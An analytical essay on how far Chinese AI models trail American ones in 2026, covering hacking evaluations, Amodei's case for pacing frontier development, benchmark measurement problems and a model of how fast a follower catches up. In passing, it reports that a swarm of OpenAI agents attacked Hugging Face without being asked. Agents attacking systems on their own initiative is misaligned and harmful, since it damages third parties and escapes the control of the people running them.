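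The same few months would help an attacker more than a defender. Defenders have to repair thousands of flaws and persuade millions of people to update, while an attacker may need only one flaw that still works, and can keep what it steals after the lead is gone. An attacker can also turn a lead into power within hours. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they did from earlier automated bug-finding tools, but accept that attackers could have the advantage at first if developers are careless about releases.

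A rival that trails only in reliability is also closer than its scores make it look. If K3 succeeds in one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Repeated attempts can be cheap. AISI estimated that a full run on the simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro gets stuck so early that more attempts might not help. Against a real company, repeated failures would give the defenders more chances to notice the attack.

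None of this makes a few months' lead in hacking decisive in Bostrom's sense. No published test has shown a model defeating a well-defended network, let alone disabling a rival state before it could respond. Among defenders, those months mainly helped organisations that were ready to patch quickly.

### Whether hacking can stand for AI in general

AISI warned readers, with good reason, not to draw conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. Hacking may spread unusually fast because a program can often check whether an attack worked, which suits the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for maths and code. But American companies block many requests for exploits, which leaves rivals less to copy and could instead make the spread unusually slow. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain K3's poor results on exploits. That would make sense if Moonshot had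 copied general skills from models that refused to show it how to attack software, but nobody has tested the idea.

The lag varies even within cybersecurity, so a single figure for the field hides the difference between finding bugs and exploiting them. Axios reported in June that some open models were already finding bugs about as well as Mythos, although turning a bug into a working attack proved much harder for K3. Anthropic had also found that Opus 4.6 was far better at identifying flaws than at exploiting them.

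The pace of progress seems to carry over from one field to another better than followers' lag does. AISI calculated from tests by METR, an American research organisation, that the length of software tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.2 months, close to its own figure of 4.7 months for hacking. But followers can be much further behind in one field than in another, even when both advance at the same speed. In June, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis put GLM-5.2 alongside GPT-5.5 in a general ranking. On AISI's simulated network, however, GPT-5.5 had taken full control in three of ten attempts, while GLM-5.2 typically stalled at step 11.

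## The 2026 dispute over how large a lead over China is enough

In September 2026 Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that American companies should slow down frontier AI development, which he called pacing, to leave time for safety work. But he thought they could slow down only by as much as they led China. If they slowed more than that, he wrote in a passage that Qian quotes, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". If he was right, the size of the lead determined how much extra safety work the United States had time for.

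Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Companies would keep training models throughout. Only the agreement with authoritarian states would remove the limit Amodei described, because the earlier steps would not slow China.

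Most estimates put the lead at well under a year, so Amodei wants democracies to make it as large as possible. Anthropic had argued earlier in 2026 that democracies must stay ahead and that compute was their main advantage. Pacing gave the company a new reason for a policy it already supported.

According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace AI progress. President Trump opposed slowing down because, he said, "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

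### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Stanford University's annual AI Index compares the best American and Chinese models (reported by Caixin Global, 2026). The company Artificial Analysis ranks individual models, and ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported its ranking in mid-September. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluated a DeepSeek model in May. Its estimate of China's lag circulated in a forum discussion titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*.

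| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models from any country | 4 months, or 8 points, on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | A DeepSeek model and American models | About 8 months |
| Stanford, April 2026 | Top model from each country | 2.7 per cent |
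| Artificial Analysis, September 2026 | Kimi K3 and all other models | Ninth place |

These results differ partly because they compare different models. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but a Chinese company can keep its best model closed. Epoch AI's two averages also cover different periods.

Even for the same models, a gap in points does not convert neatly into months. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the eight-point gap between open-weight and closed models would represent

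$$\frac{8}{14} \times 12 \approx 6.9 \text{ months}$$

but Epoch AI's own figure is four. Both can be right, because companies improve their models in jumps. Suppose one closed model scores 150 in January and another scores 158 in April. An open-weight model that scores 150 in May is eight points behind the leader, but it has matched a model only four months older.

Chinese and American models' scores also rarely match exactly. If a Chinese model scores 150 in July, and American models scored 148 in January and 152 in May, the Chinese model is six months or two months behind, depending on which American model the analyst compares it with. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results, which would give a gap of about four months in this example.

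Epoch AI dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead measured this way, because American companies often hold their best models back while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are the author's estimate. The correction should be smaller if, as Anthropic reports, Chinese laboratories are now keeping their best models private too.

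Stanford's 2.7 per cent is the hardest figure to interpret. A percentage gap depends on where the scale starts, and many scales start at an arbitrary point. Epoch AI's eight-point gap is about 5 per cent of GPT-5's score, which sounds like near parity. If Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, the same gap would be 16 per cent.

CAISI's figure draws on secret tests, which developers can't train on but which outsiders have to trust CAISI to run fairly. A commenter in the forum discussion thought DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests, so that it did worse on tasks it had not seen. The commenter also gave a reading less charitable to the US government, that it had found American models best on tests only it could run. The joint test of Kimi K3 with Britain's AISI is easier to trust because a second government took part and, according to The Decoder, the exploit test came from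 Carnegie Mellon University.

### Kimi K3's rise and fall

When Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that K3 also topped a coding leaderboard within hours. On 22 July, Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) said that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. In late 2022, some experts had put the lead at three years or more.

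The next day UK AISI and CAISI published tests showing that K3 was far behind the leading American models at hacking. "Weeks" was a fair description of the gap in some other skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model* reports that K3 ranked first in designing web pages and similar software, up from 18th for Moonshot's previous model, and won about 76 per cent of direct comparisons. It ranked ninth on general text.

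By mid-September K3 had fallen from third to ninth in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models. Six slightly better models would have lowered its rank as much as six much better ones. The ranking therefore doesn't show that China was only weeks behind when K3 was third, or that its lag had grown by the time K3 was ninth. Epoch AI's index would be a better guide to the size of the lag and whether it had grown.

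The midpoint of AISI's range for how far open-weight models lag in hacking fell from eight months to five and a half. That drop doesn't imply that the gap will reach zero. NDTV quotes Srinivas Padmanabhuni, a technology executive, as saying of open-weight models, "What took 10 months now takes four, and soon there won't be a gap". He was comparing the top of AISI's earlier range with the bottom of its newer one, which exaggerates the narrowing.

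David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that K3 showed the United States could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* cited a columnist's remark that such advances could be a "gift" to American AI companies arguing against regulation. By Sacks's reasoning, K3's fall to ninth place should have made regulation less risky.

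### Why the fear survives the measurements

On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable with pacing. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

Qian thinks the disagreement is mainly psychological. Epoch AI's index has consistently put China behind, but people worry that China has a hidden advantage or that its other strengths will soon help it overtake the United States. She examines six of these strengths: talent, electricity, data, success in selling AI, the popularity of its open-weight models, and how widely its economy uses AI. In her view, people mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for capabilities, and treat single examples as representative.

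The CIA made the first mistake when it treated plans for a Soviet computer network as evidence of capability. According to Qian, people make a modern version of this mistake when they read Chinese policy documents as descriptions of what China can already do. An example of the third mistake involves a few famous researchers returning from America.

Electricity is an example of the second. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but its industry uses almost two thirds of that, and extra power does little for a developer that doesn't have enough chips. Qian also points out that China has less electricity per person, but this is a weaker argument because a data centre depends on spare supply, not supply per person.

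Her case on data is stronger. Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, and China's largest platforms keep outsiders from collecting their content. Developers in both countries therefore start with much the same web data, most of it Western. Raw text also matters less than it used to. She cites an estimate that the first stage of training took 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 7 per cent by late 2026.

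Qian overstates her case when she writes that China is "nowhere close to catching up", because a seven-month lag is short by most standards. Her psychological explanation is also hard to test, since people may fear hidden advantages simply because they are hard to rule out. One test would be to ask officials now how far behind China would have to be for them to accept slower development. If China later fell that far behind and they asked for a larger lead, Qian would have good evidence, but she would be wrong about them if they accepted the slowdown.

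### What the public tests can't measure

Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China has models it does not make public, so outsiders have "limited visibility into their true capabilities". He added that the real gap might be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. People worried about China tend to consider only the possibility that it is smaller.

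Nobody can prove that a secret model doesn't exist, but analysts can use later releases to limit their estimates of how good it could have been. If a Chinese company had been six months ahead of its public models in January, it should have been able to release something close to the frontier by July. One release that falls short is only weak evidence against a hidden lead, because the company might still be holding back. Several years of such releases would be fairly good evidence against a large hidden lead, at least for companies that want customers. They would provide almost no evidence about a military laboratory that never meant to release its model. To assess such a laboratory, analysts would need evidence of large numbers of chips and of the people working with them.

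Public tests of mathematics or coding can also miss what armies do with AI. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", what matters is how fast a country deploys them and whether it can connect them to its command systems. A three-month gap between models could then disappear. Military exercises and equipment already in service would be much better evidence than China's stated aim of overtaking the United States by 2030, which American intelligence agencies reported in their 2026 threat assessment.

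But The Cipher Brief also says that armed forces take years to absorb new AI, which makes a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" to them. If so, losing that lead by slowing down would do little military harm. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) similarly asks Amodei how a marginal advantage in frontier models becomes military domination. He agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it.

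Some analysts, including people at Georgetown's CSET, point to Chinese research on routes to advanced AI other than language models. If one of these routes worked, an index built from tests of language models might be slow to show it. A system that did something language models could not do with the same compute would be evidence that such a route works. That possibility would become less plausible if several years passed without such a system.

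### What happens when the leader stops

Amodei's limit assumes that China would keep its speed if the United States slowed down. The limit would be too strict if Chinese developers, who learn a good deal from American ones, also slowed down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this possibility with one leader and one follower.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. If $a$ is the speed of its own research, $G$ is the gap in capability and $\delta$ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, then

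$$\text{follower's speed} = a + \delta G$$

If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn as the gap shrinks, so it slows down. Suppose the follower was keeping pace with the leader until then, and its own research continues at a constant speed. Gan's formula for the time $T$ it needs to catch up can then be written as

$$T = L \times \frac{-\ln(1-s)}{s}$$

where $L$ is the lag when the leader stops and $s$ is the share of the follower's progress that came from diffusion at that moment. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would catch up in exactly $L$ months. One that learned a lot would take longer.

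In the full version, compute doubles every six months and better AI speeds up research. The scenario begins once AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. All the followers in the table start six months behind and at the same speed. The leader stops all its capability research at the start, while the follower continues.

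| Share of progress from diffusion | Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (main scenario) | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months |

The 12 months in the main scenario is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project. Gan calculated the 81 per cent backwards from that figure, and nobody has measured it. The 61 per cent is also a chosen value. In that case the follower relies less on the leader and more on its own research, and catches up in 9.1 months, compared with 9.3 under the simple formula.

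Estimates of compute suggest that the 61 per cent case may be the more realistic of the two. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower whose own research runs at 0.13 of the leader's pace has about one fifty-eighth of the leader's compute. At 0.27, it has about one fourteenth. ChinaTalk puts the American advantage in compute at roughly 16 to one, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at about nine to one. But Parrack also estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. By Gan's rule, the follower's own research would then run at 0.53 of the leader's pace, and it would catch up in six to seven and a half months.

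If two rivals are equally far behind, the one that copies less is therefore more dangerous to a leader that stops. People who say that Chinese developers depend heavily on copying also tend to say that the United States can't safely slow down, but the more China depends on copying, the longer the United States could stop before China caught up. Making copying harder would also give the leader more time, as long as the follower could not make up the loss through its own research. In the main scenario, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

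The simple formula also gives a rough answer to Qian's question. If 61 per cent of China's progress came from diffusion, the United States would need a lead of about eight months to stop for one year and about 16 months to stop for two. The lead needed for two years is probably larger, because China's own research would speed up as it got more chips. With the average lag of seven months estimated by Epoch AI, the United States could stop for about 11 months. It could stop for about 6 months with Epoch AI's shortest lag and about 22 with its longest, so uncertainty about the lag matters at least as much as uncertainty about diffusion.

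Amodei proposes slowing down rather than stopping, which uses up less of the lead. In Gan's main scenario, the leader can cut the share of its compute used for capability research from 50 per cent to about 0.85 per cent and still finish first. That stretches the 18 months to 47, so a six-month lead gives the leader more than two extra years, but the follower has almost caught up by the end. The result depends on the follower's research being very slow. In the 61 per cent case, the leader would have to keep using about 3.6 per cent of its compute for capability research to be sure of staying ahead.

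Staying ahead may also not be enough to prevent a disaster. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's pessimistic judgement that a leader developing AI at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With both countries racing, the chance is 80 per cent. If the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research, it falls to 29 per cent. This assumes that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. If the follower's AI stays dangerous, the chance after the pause is 94 per cent. The starting figures are guesses, but the result depends heavily on what the leader can do about its rival's AI.

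An agreement with China, Amodei's last step, avoids that problem only if each side can detect cheating in time. Both countries would keep acquiring chips during a joint pause, so a country that secretly restarted later would progress faster. In the 61 per cent case, a follower needs 5.9 months to catch up if it cheats after one year, and about three and a half months if it cheats after two. Gan calculates that an agreement in this case would be worth its monitoring costs for only eight months, compared with almost 19 in the main scenario. Both figures depend on illustrative values for what each government would gain or lose, but inspectors would have to work faster each year whatever those values were.

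Parrack thinks the lag in months is the wrong thing to protect. He estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally good AI. An American laboratory could therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety, then match its Chinese counterpart's speed with part of its compute. This is a good answer to the fear that a lost lead can never be recovered, provided the advantage in chips lasts. Parrack calls the current lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy American methods or steal model weights, and he wants companies to use the time gained by pacing to improve their security.

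Companies could also keep building at full speed but test finished models for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held their models back for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer for newer models to learn from, so the true gap might hardly change. That seems right for copying from released models, but not for theft or for ideas that employees take with them when they change jobs. But Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis can compare only the models they can test, so their figures would at first show China catching up by as much as six months. Officials alarmed by K3's third place would probably be alarmed again.
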